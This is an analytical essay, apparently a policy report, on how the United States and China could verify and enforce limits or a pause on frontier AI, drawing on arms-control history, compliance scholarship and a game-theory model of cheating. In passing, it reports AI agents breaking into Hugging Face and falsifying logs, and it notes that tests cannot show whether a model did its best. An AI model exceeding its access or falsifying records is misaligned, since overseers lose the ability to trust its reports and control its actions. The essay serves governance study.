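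Repeating the training also requires the developer's code, data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by a large group of researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, suggests installing verification hardware in data centres and building a "mutually verified data center" that both sides trust. Inspectors could have the training repeated there and learn only whether the result matched. The report concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

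In the late 1990s, American and Russian nuclear experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency tried something similar. They developed equipment that measured the plutonium in a sealed container and showed only a green or a red light. The host had to be sure that the equipment leaked nothing, and the inspector that the host had not rigged it. No treaty has yet used the equipment. A trusted data centre would be far more complicated, and each government would wonder whether the other had hidden something in the chips.

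*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is more pessimistic. It argues that the difficulties of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution, and that there is no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology they had no ready substitute for. The second point is more worrying because it suggests that governments might refuse limits even if engineers found a way to verify them.

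AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for new hardware. Inspectors could work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the equipment by hand. They could also have AI agents search company data for signs of a violation. The article argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is probably true of declared sites, if the inspectors don't rely too much on the companies' own AI agents, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs. But this method also reveals more than any other. After a year at OpenAI, a Chinese inspector would know a great deal about how to build a frontier model, and Trump has said that he does not want to open up American AI.

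### Watching research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) examines how governments could check the research ban that accompanies the proposed compute cap. Research is harder to monitor than chips because developing a good idea takes so little equipment. The paper cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher, who also led the compute cap proposal, knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

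AI systems may soon do most of this research. That would make secret projects easier to run, because they would need chips and a copy of a capable model but would no longer need to recruit rare experts. However, governments could monitor AI systems far more closely than would be ethical with people.

Some features of AI research help the inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project will eventually have reason to use many chips. Scher suggests that anyone who trains a model on monitored chips should have to submit the code, which software would check for unfamiliar methods. A hidden laboratory might still discover a better algorithm on eight chips, but it could not use the algorithm in a monitored data centre without being detected. There are also few people who can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses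 that banning the research would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

Scher lists 28 methods of checking. The easiest to start would be whistleblowing, interviews, traditional intelligence work and signed statements from several employees that their organisation is doing no banned research. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence the best ways to find secret projects. A government could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who exposed a state's secret AI project would risk prison, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

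The record of such informants is mixed. Pasechnik revealed a huge programme, but only after it had been running for about fifteen years. Coe and Vaynman write that the world learned about most of Iraq's biological weapons programme because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Defectors can provide excellent evidence, but no one can control when they come forward, which matters because a pause on AI could fail within months.

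Interviews are easier to plan. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but researchers are unlikely to accuse their government with an official in the room. The Convention also lets a party demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory. The other party may not refuse, but no party has ever used this right.

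Arms control treaties since the 1970s have allowed each side to watch the other with satellites and have forbidden interference with that monitoring. An AI agreement could likewise forbid the parties from hiding data centres from satellites. It could hardly protect other kinds of spying, because neither government would promise to let the other hack its laboratories.

Other methods need years of work. One would use software to scan everything people ask AI models, and everything the models answer, for banned research. It would have to cover nearly all the chips that can run a capable model. Scher warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression, since a Chinese official reading users' questions to find secret AI research, for example, would also find dissidents.

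Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty would ban and who would do the inspecting. The first gap makes the whole scheme hard to judge. Inspectors could check a ban on all new training fairly easily, by separating training from use. To enforce a ban on research that "advances capabilities", they would have to read the work and predict its effects, and American and Chinese inspectors might well disagree. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be.

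### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a verified slowdown is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of AI chips in audited data centres called "whitesites". AI would develop quickly in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, once models matched human geniuses, the developers would pause to work on alignment before deploying millions of them. The plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology, and assumes it would take someone about ten years to build up computing power that nobody can track.

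Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outside groups can check their work, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If every company published its methods, inspectors would have much less to steal. But the country with the best methods would immediately give up that advantage, and a secret project would get the methods without having to develop them.

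The secret project might also have plenty of chips. If the world had ten million chips like the H100, the untracked 1.5% would come to 150,000. They could carry out 10²⁴ operations in less than four hours and 10²⁶ in about 15 days. No single cheat is likely to control them all, but even a tenth of them could reach 10²⁶ in about five months. Governments would therefore need good intelligence on the untracked chips.

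Readers who discussed the plan online disagreed about its openness. One wanted to restrict the spread of research ideas, in case somebody found an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. To prevent a breakout, he would have put Chinese inspectors in American laboratories and American inspectors in Chinese ones. Another reader replied that both governments would then learn of the algorithm, and each could secretly use it for a breakout of its own.

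### Auditing the developers' procedures

In two articles for the website Just Security, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) propose verifying how companies develop AI. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain how frontier AI is developed and deployed in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

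Audits suit process-based commitments because an auditor can check whether a developer took the promised steps without judging whether the model is safe. For example, the auditor could compare the dates of the tests with the release date, look for gaps in the records and repeat a few tests. If the auditor came from a third country that both governments trusted, it could report only whether the developer had complied, without showing either government the files. But auditors examine the work a company shows them, so they could confirm that OpenAI or DeepSeek had stopped a declared training run while a secret government project continued elsewhere.

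### What is ready now

An agreement that began this winter would have to rely on declarations, visits, satellites, interviews and informants. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has urged faster development of verification technology. Faster development would help even if no treaty were expected, because a government that wants a pause after a disaster will have only the tools that already exist. A pause has two rows in the table because limits on training are much easier to check than limits on research.

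| Procedure | What a rival could verify | Cost in secrecy | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | That the agreed tests took place and that the scores are genuine; not that the model did its best | Low for audited records; high if foreigners handle the model; moderate with a trusted data centre | Audits now; a trusted data centre in a few years |
| Disclosure | That reports match victims' records and informants' accounts; rarely that a report is complete | Low, apart from details of unrepaired flaws | Now |
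| Pause on large training runs | The number of declared chips, their location and, later, their use; hidden chips only in part | High with resident inspectors; lower with sensors, fingerprints or run-only chips | Visits and satellites now; checks on use in a few years |
| Pause on research | That declared laboratories follow the rules; small secret projects mostly by luck or good spying | Very high, since inspectors must read research and perhaps users' questions | Interviews and informants now; automated checks after years of work, and only once the parties define the banned research |

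## What makes a party keep its word when breaking it would pay?

Inspectors can tell a government that its rival has skipped a test or secretly trained a forbidden model, but they cannot make the rival stop. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" He argued that good inspections would not deter a government that expected its victims to do nothing. Scholars have since disagreed about how much punishment matters. Some believe that states mostly try to keep their promises, and that those that fail usually need help. Others reply that states keep most of their promises because they avoid making difficult ones.

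### Help or punishment

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues for helping states keep their commitments. It starts from the assumption that states are generally inclined to obey the treaties they sign. Officials have little time, so they follow an existing rule instead of working out each day whether obeying it is in their country's interest. Governments also shape treaties to suit their interests during negotiations, and officials, like other people, feel that they ought to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this inclination by counting cases, since it is hard to say, for example, how many years of Iraq respecting Turkey's border would offset its invasion of Kuwait.

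When a state does break a treaty, Chayes and Chayes think the usual causes are unclear wording, a government too weak to do what it promised, or the time it takes to change an economy. Washington accused the Soviet Union every year of violating arms control agreements, but they consider every charge debatable except one about a radar station at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. They recommend clearer rules, technical help and more openness. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective, so governments rarely use them.

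This account fits some AI commitments well. A small country might miss a testing deadline because it has no qualified testers, and a fine would not give it any. The United States and China have plenty of engineers and money, so only the point about unclear wording would often apply to commitments between them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that a high rate of compliance may only mean that states promised little, since states choose which treaties to join. They compared this to school orchestras that make few mistakes even though their district has cut rehearsals by 75%. A school board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

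Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently than they would without it. In their main example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. An agreement to cut these by 5% will last if each country expects two rounds of retaliation for a breach. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, and even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

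The arms control record partly supports them. The 1972 freeze on land-based missile launchers kept the United States and the Soviet Union at about the number they already had or were building, and their next agreement left room for 50% to 70% more nuclear weapons. In trade, governments strengthened the penalties as they made the rules more demanding. Until 1995, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. Since then, the World Trade Organization (WTO) has had to approve retaliation unless every member objects. But even this system depends on the great powers. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body since 2017. That body now has no judges, so a losing country can escape a ruling by appealing it.

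The treaties at the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because they made deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing. That does not justify discounting the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which eliminated a whole class of weapons four years before the Soviet Union ended. But each side could respond to cheating by building the missiles again. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of a breach.

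Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet nearly every owner installed them. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, while discharges at sea had rarely been seen. Port officials could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Openness and punishment both mattered, and they worked because governments had replaced a rule about results with a rule about equipment. This suggests that process-based commitments on AI could work too, provided that developers who ignore them face consequences.

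### The record of treaties

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured what a treaty had achieved, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The team analysed 53 treaties in the end, one of its members told Nautilus. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the team converted the results to a common statistical scale.

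In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. They compared four design features in the other treaties, which covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. Treaties with procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency did no better than treaties without them.

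This is a correlation, and the orchestra problem affects it too, since governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The enforcement category may also be broader than it sounds, since the plan for the review, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" alongside fines. The team looked only at treaties among more than two countries, which excludes most of the American–Soviet agreements that a deal between the United States and China would resemble.

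Inspections can still be useful despite the result for transparency, because a government cannot punish a breach it has not noticed. But the result suggests that publishing reports changes little if nobody acts on them. Two other findings are mildly encouraging for the United States and China. Treaties negotiated in small groups tended to have larger effects. The effects also appeared mostly at signing and were much weaker when states ratified the treaty or when it took legal force, so a political commitment may lose less than lawyers would expect by never becoming a treaty.

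### How AI companies have kept their pledges

Company pledges show what happens with almost no enforcement. Fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

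A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the researchers counted only public evidence and just one of the eight commitments called for public reports. Companies also have good reason not to disclose how they guard their model weights, and some signatories hardly develop models at all.

The pledge was loosely worded. The first seven companies made promises only about models more powerful than any yet released, so a company whose models lagged behind GPT-4 had promised nothing about them. Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge had changed a company's behavior, because the company might have done the same without it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report, about six months after making a promise, what they have done to keep it.

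The Seoul commitments of 2024 were more demanding. By late 2025 twelve companies, none of them Chinese, had published the safety frameworks the commitments call for. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, with results from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not said at what level of capability they would stop development, which was central to the Seoul promise. But the criteria are stricter than the pledge, so a company could score badly and still have kept its word.

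Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report led to the best-known accusation of a breach. Google published a short report on 16 April and a fuller one later that month. It said the March release was experimental and that it would publish the report once the model was generally available, although the public could already use it. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. OpenAI had also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April, saying it was not a frontier model.

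Chayes and Chayes would see this as a dispute over an unclear word. The Seoul text requires companies to be open about how they carry out their promises, but sets no date for a report on each model. Yet both companies interpreted the uncertainty in a way that let them release sooner, and neither faced a penalty. Two governments that wanted to avoid the same argument could define release as the first day anyone outside the company can use a model.

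Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it openly rewrote the policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It did so not because the rule was unclear or it lacked engineers, but because it concluded, as a player in the prisoner's dilemma would, that stopping alone would set it back a lot and make the world little safer.

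Some of the record is encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own work later in 2026, at some loss to themselves. California has also made pledges harder to ignore. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. They may still rewrite the framework if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

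### The price of an honest pause

Companies lost little by not fully keeping their pledges. A government that secretly broke a pause might gain a decisive lead over its rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates what it would take to prevent this. Gan describes a leading country and a follower that both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and either can secretly start again. As in the worked example of testing, each does better by cheating if nobody is watching, but Gan adds a cost for monitoring and a limit on the time to respond.

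He supposes that each country values its survival at 1 and control over AI at 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out, meaning it makes a secret advance that the other does not answer. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. An open race gives each 1.0. A successful breakout gives the country that attempts it 3.2 and the other 0.6.

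Monitoring uncovers a secret advance at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the other side has a response window of *w* months before the breakout becomes decisive. The chance of at least one finding in that window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets only the open-race payoff of 1.0. Cheating is therefore worth 1 + 2.2e^(−*mw*) on average, while honesty is worth 2.5. Honesty is the better choice if *mw* is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Under this deterrence bound, halving the window doubles the *m* required.

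The participation bound is the highest rate of monitoring that both countries will accept. Each gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, and Gan sets each country's loss from monitoring at 27*m*, where *m* is the number of findings a month. Neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month, because above that rate it would be better off in a race.

Both bounds can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. At the start of his pause the window is 12 months, so 0.032 findings a month are enough. Monitoring at that rate has only a 32% chance of uncovering a secret advance in time, and the threat of a race provides the rest of the deterrence.

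A rival that cheated anyway would succeed two times out of three, which many governments would find uncomfortable. Catching nine cheats out of ten would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

### Why the time runs out

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but this help shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research.

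Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts to cheat after a year has four times the compute it had at the beginning, although the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. It would catch up in 8.61 months, or in 5.74 months if it started to cheat after 24 months.

After 18.9 months of pause, the window falls below the critical 6.89 months. From then on, the monitoring needed to keep the follower honest costs more than the pause is worth. At month 24, for instance, each country would have 0.7 left after paying for monitoring, compared with 1.0 from a race.

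| Version of the pause | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
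| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never starts |

In the version of Gan's model with matched safety research, both countries do the same amount of safety research and check each other's work. Gan estimates that this cuts the risk of a catastrophe during cooperation by about a third. That makes the pause more valuable, so each side will spend more on monitoring it and has less to gain by breaking it. In the version with cheap monitoring, the pause holds for as long as the model applies. The pause lasts 36 months, and a country that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before it ended.

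The last row shows the risk if China closes the gap in chips. Even if China were still six months behind in capability, it could catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months, and the pause could not begin unless monitoring became much cheaper.

Gan assumes that compute will keep growing, but a treaty could limit that growth. If both countries stopped adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would no longer shrink. This is a good reason to include new data centres in a pause, although governments that want AI throughout their economies would resist.

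### What Gan leaves out

Gan's dates are illustrations of how the parts of the problem fit together, not forecasts. He acknowledges that he had no evidence for the values he assigned to survival and control. He also assumes that findings are always true, that everyone can see them, and that a country that has begun to cheat cannot change its mind. Even where the conditions for a pause hold, the countries may still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

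The cost of monitoring covers only resources such as inspectors and equipment. It leaves out the secrets that inspections expose, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Gan assumes a monitoring cost of 27*m*, and the pause can begin only if that cost is at most 47*m*. If including lost secrecy raised the assumed cost by three quarters, the two countries would never start the pause.

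Gan also fixes the follower's response window at 12 months, even though growing compute would help a cheating leader too. If that window shrinks as well, and a year of full-speed progress is enough to make the leader's breakout decisive, the pause holds only until month 12.4.

His most doubtful assumption is that the follower wins its prize as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In his own simulation, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, because it has far more compute. The calculation therefore applies only if a country can exploit even a temporary lead, for example by disabling its rival's weapons.

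### Answering a breach in kind

Gan's model depends on the honest side restarting its programme once it learns of a breach. This is the simplest punishment because it needs no court and no allies, but the resulting race is dangerous for both sides. With the numbers Gan chose, the threat is still believable because restarting gives the honest side 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6.

When he instead uses the much higher risks of the scenario behind his model, in which a race has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat to restart would work only after 6.1 months of shared safety research had made a race survivable enough, and the pause would then hold only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario with a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat works from the first day, but the pause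 is worth so little that it ends almost immediately. Governments need to fear a race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that their threats to restart stop being credible.

Retaliating in kind works better for a pause than for procedures such as testing or incident warnings. If China secretly skipped its tests for biological weapons, the United States would gain nothing by skipping its own, since an untested American model could hurt Americans first. If a government stopped sending incident warnings because its rival had withheld one, both sides would be more likely to misread an accident. Downs and colleagues point out that a punishment can differ in kind from the breach, as long as the cheating state loses at least as much as it gained.

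### Trade, chips and shared benefits

The United States and China have shown that they can hurt each other through trade. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Within a month the two governments had suspended the main measures. Trade measures like these are strong enough to punish a serious breach of an AI commitment.

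The United States and China already use trade restrictions for other purposes, which makes them less effective as penalties for breaking an AI agreement. A penalty deters only if a state can avoid it by complying, and China faces American chip controls whatever it does about AI safety. Washington could create an incentive by relaxing particular controls for as long as China complied. For example, it could again let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, which the Commerce Department restricted in November.

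The closest precedent is a September 2015 agreement on hacking. While the United States was preparing sanctions, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. The following year the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, though the decline had begun in 2014. By late 2018, during a trade war, American officials were saying China had broken the promise. The threat of sanctions may have worked while China still had something to gain from good relations.

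Chip controls would also change Gan's calculation, even if nobody used them as a punishment. If they slowed the follower's research by a quarter, the follower would need 13.5 months to catch a paused leader instead of 12. If better protection of the leader's algorithms halved the rate at which ideas spread, catching up would take 14.9 months.

But a follower that expects to do worse in a race also has less reason to keep the agreement. When Gan gives the leader 55% of control instead of half, the pause holds only until month 10.8, because the follower gets less from cooperating while a successful breakout is worth as much as before. Besides causing quarrels, chip controls can therefore give the leader more time to respond but also give the follower more reason to cheat.

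States can also reserve benefits for those that comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. Downs and colleagues doubt that the Protocol initially required members to do much more than they would have done anyway. They suggest that a small group of committed states can set itself stricter rules than a large one, because it can exclude states that would often break them. An AI agreement cannot exclude either the United States or China, so it would have to make cooperation worth more to both.

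In Gan's model, shared safety research would give each side a reason to keep its word, because the sharing would stop if either side cheated. But withholding safety methods from a careless rival would make an accident more likely, so commercial benefits are safer to withdraw.

### Reputation and domestic law

A state that breaks a treaty may also find it harder to make the next one. Chayes and Chayes argue that, without a treaty, the United States would have answered a Soviet missile defence system with one of its own or with some other limited move. If Moscow had built the same system in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, they argue, it would have met hostility on every front and put all cooperation at risk for years.

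The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk suggests that wanting a new treaty can lead a state to comply with an old one. The Reagan administration said it could not conclude a new treaty on strategic arms until Moscow dealt with the radar. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle it. But the radar was an enormous building that satellites could photograph. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme did not harm its reputation while it stayed secret. A government that expected AI to give it permanent superiority might also care little about future treaties.

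Governments can strengthen a promise by writing it into domestic law. Downs and colleagues note that enforcement grew stronger as European integration deepened, because European law increasingly became part of the member states' domestic law. A law binding American and Chinese companies to a pause would work well against a company that cheated without its government's knowledge. Engineers could report a violation to a regulator, and officials who wanted to help the company would have to break their own country's law.

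Enforcement through domestic courts would work much less well against a government that had decided to cheat. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so Washington would not count on them to restrain a secret state programme. American courts are independent, but Congress can override a treaty. In 1972 a federal appeals court refused to stop the United States from importing minerals from Rhodesia in breach of UN sanctions, because Congress had chosen to allow the trade. Either government could also exempt its armed forces from the start.

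### Threats against a rival's projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a much harsher deterrent. It argues that if one state seemed about to gain decisive power from AI, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept the result. They might begin by spying and covertly damaging training runs, and could go as far as missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the position of the great powers. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states agree on the steps of escalation and build data centres far from cities.

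Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warned that the idea could encourage pre-emptive attacks. In the Cold War each side threatened to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas here a government would have to decide from incomplete intelligence that a rival's project was about to become decisive, and then strike a nuclear power first. David Abecassis, who also worked on the proposal for a compute cap, argued that the threat could deter only if states drew clearer red lines, well short of the dangerous point.

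Sabotage does have one advantage over restarting a paused programme, which is that it slows the cheat down without speeding anyone else up. A covert attack that spoiled six months of secret training would give the honest side six more months to respond, and nobody would have to build a more dangerous model. However, the attacker has to know where the training is happening. A state that feared such attacks would spread its chips over many hidden sites and be even less willing to declare its data centres.

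## When do disputes over the rules break an agreement?

Governments can argue about an agreement for years and still keep it in force. The United States and the Soviet Union accused each other of violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty throughout the 1980s, but it lasted until 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, by contrast, ended in 2019 after five years of argument, mostly about one Russian missile. Whether an agreement survives depends largely on what the parties are arguing about. For example, they can use evidence to establish what happened, but not to convince each other that a rule is fair.

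### Five kinds of dispute

| What the parties dispute | Example from an AI agreement | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many operations did a training run use? | Logs, inspections or a repeat of the run |
| The meaning of a rule | Does "human control" require an officer to approve each strike, or only the whole operation? | More exact wording, or a settlement of the single case |
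| Who decides | Can a joint commission rule that a Chinese model failed a test, or only Beijing? | A procedure that both accepted in advance |
| Fairness | Does a cap on training keep China permanently behind? | A new bargain |
| A quarrel about something else | Should Beijing stop sending incident warnings because of American chip controls? | A settlement of the other quarrel, or a habit of keeping the two apart |

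A dispute can change from one kind to another. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ operations. A Chinese developer uses 8 × 10²³ operations on pre-training, 3 × 10²³ on letting the model attempt mathematics problems, and 10²³ on training it on the successful attempts. Washington adds these up, gets 1.2 × 10²⁴ and alleges a breach. Beijing replies that a model attempting problems is in use, not in training, so the run used only 9 × 10²³.

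Both governments accept the developer's logs but disagree about what counts as training, so they need a definition, and more inspectors would not help. If Washington asks a joint commission for one, Beijing may object that foreigners have no right to judge a Chinese company. It may then say that the cap was only ever meant to hold China back.

### A radar and a missile

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. This one was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The two governments agreed on the radar's location but disputed its purpose, which satellite images could not establish.

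The two governments discussed the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, a body of American and Soviet officials that dealt with complaints in private. The Commission had worked well in the 1970s. For instance, when Moscow complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view, Washington eventually made the shelters smaller. But the Commission could act only if both delegations agreed, and it made no progress on the radar for six years. The Reagan administration threatened to declare a material breach, which could have freed the United States from the treaty, but never did. In 1987 Moscow let three American congressmen walk through the unfinished building. Two years later it gave up the radar, because by then it cared more about getting a new treaty on strategic arms.

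The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing one, and in 2017 it publicly identified it as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. American intelligence believed that Russia had tested it over a longer distance from a fixed launcher and over a shorter distance from a mobile one. The treaty allowed the first kind of test for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so neither test alone would have looked like a breach.

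The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Its Special Verification Commission discussed the accusations in 2016 and 2017 without resolving them. In January 2019 Russia put the missile's container on display, but American officials stayed away because a container does not show how far a missile can fly. The United States left the treaty that August and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later.

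Both commissions failed to settle the facts, so something else must explain the different outcomes. Part of the reason is that a radar is easier to inspect than a missile's range. The parties also valued the two treaties differently. By 2018 the United States was separately complaining that the INF Treaty was unfair because it did not bind China, which had many missiles of the banned range. Even perfect evidence about the 9M729 would not have resolved that complaint.

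An AI training run is more like the missile than the radar. Other states cannot see from outside how many operations it uses, and a state that alleges a violation may be relying on intelligence it will not reveal for fear of losing the source.

### Nobody to decide, and a court that one member disabled

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It has to explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected nuclear waste was hidden. In June, one day before the notice took effect, North Korea suspended it. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, since only one day of the old notice remained.

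Other countries doubted that a state could pause its notice of withdrawal for ten years, but no body had clear authority to settle the question. The Agency reported North Korea to the Security Council, which took no action that year. Chairs of later NPT meetings avoided a ruling by having the secretariat hold North Korea's nameplate. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea nevertheless tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

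The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's disputed withdrawal because almost every other country stayed in it. An agreement between only the United States and China would end when either left, even if the validity of its withdrawal notice was disputed.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had an Appellate Body with the power to decide disputes. Three of its seven members heard each appeal. Under presidents of both parties, the United States complained that the body missed its 90-day deadline, treated its past rulings as binding and created duties that governments had never accepted.

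A 2011 ruling on China was among those Washington disliked most. The WTO's rules on subsidies cover money from "a government or any public body". American officials had treated China's state-owned companies as public bodies because the state owned most of their shares. The Appellate Body held that ownership was not enough and that a company had to exercise governmental authority. The definition of "public body" mattered so much because Washington wanted the rules to restrain China's state-run economy, and China had not joined the WTO for that purpose.

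Every WTO member had to consent to new appointments to the Appellate Body, so the United States could block them on its own. On 11 December 2019 the body had one serving member left and could no longer hear appeals. The trade rules stayed in force, and a group including China and the European Union later agreed to send their appeals against each other to arbitrators. A dispute over who decides can therefore stop an agreement's system for settling disputes from working while the agreement remains in force.

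### New START and the war in Ukraine

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Both countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions and flight bans prevented its own inspectors from travelling. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission was due to discuss this in Cairo in late November, but Russia called off the meeting days before. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty and blamed American support for Ukraine.

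The underlying dispute was about the war, although the immediate complaint was about visas and flights. The commission could not have settled a dispute about the war even if Russia had attended. Washington called Russia's suspension legally invalid and withheld the same kinds of data in return.

Yet Russia said it would respect the warhead limit until the treaty expired, though American officials later reported that it may have gone slightly over during parts of 2024. Russia also continued to announce its long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The war ended the inspections but left much of the restraint and all of the launch warnings in place. The treaty expired on schedule in February 2026.

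### When the argument turns to ends

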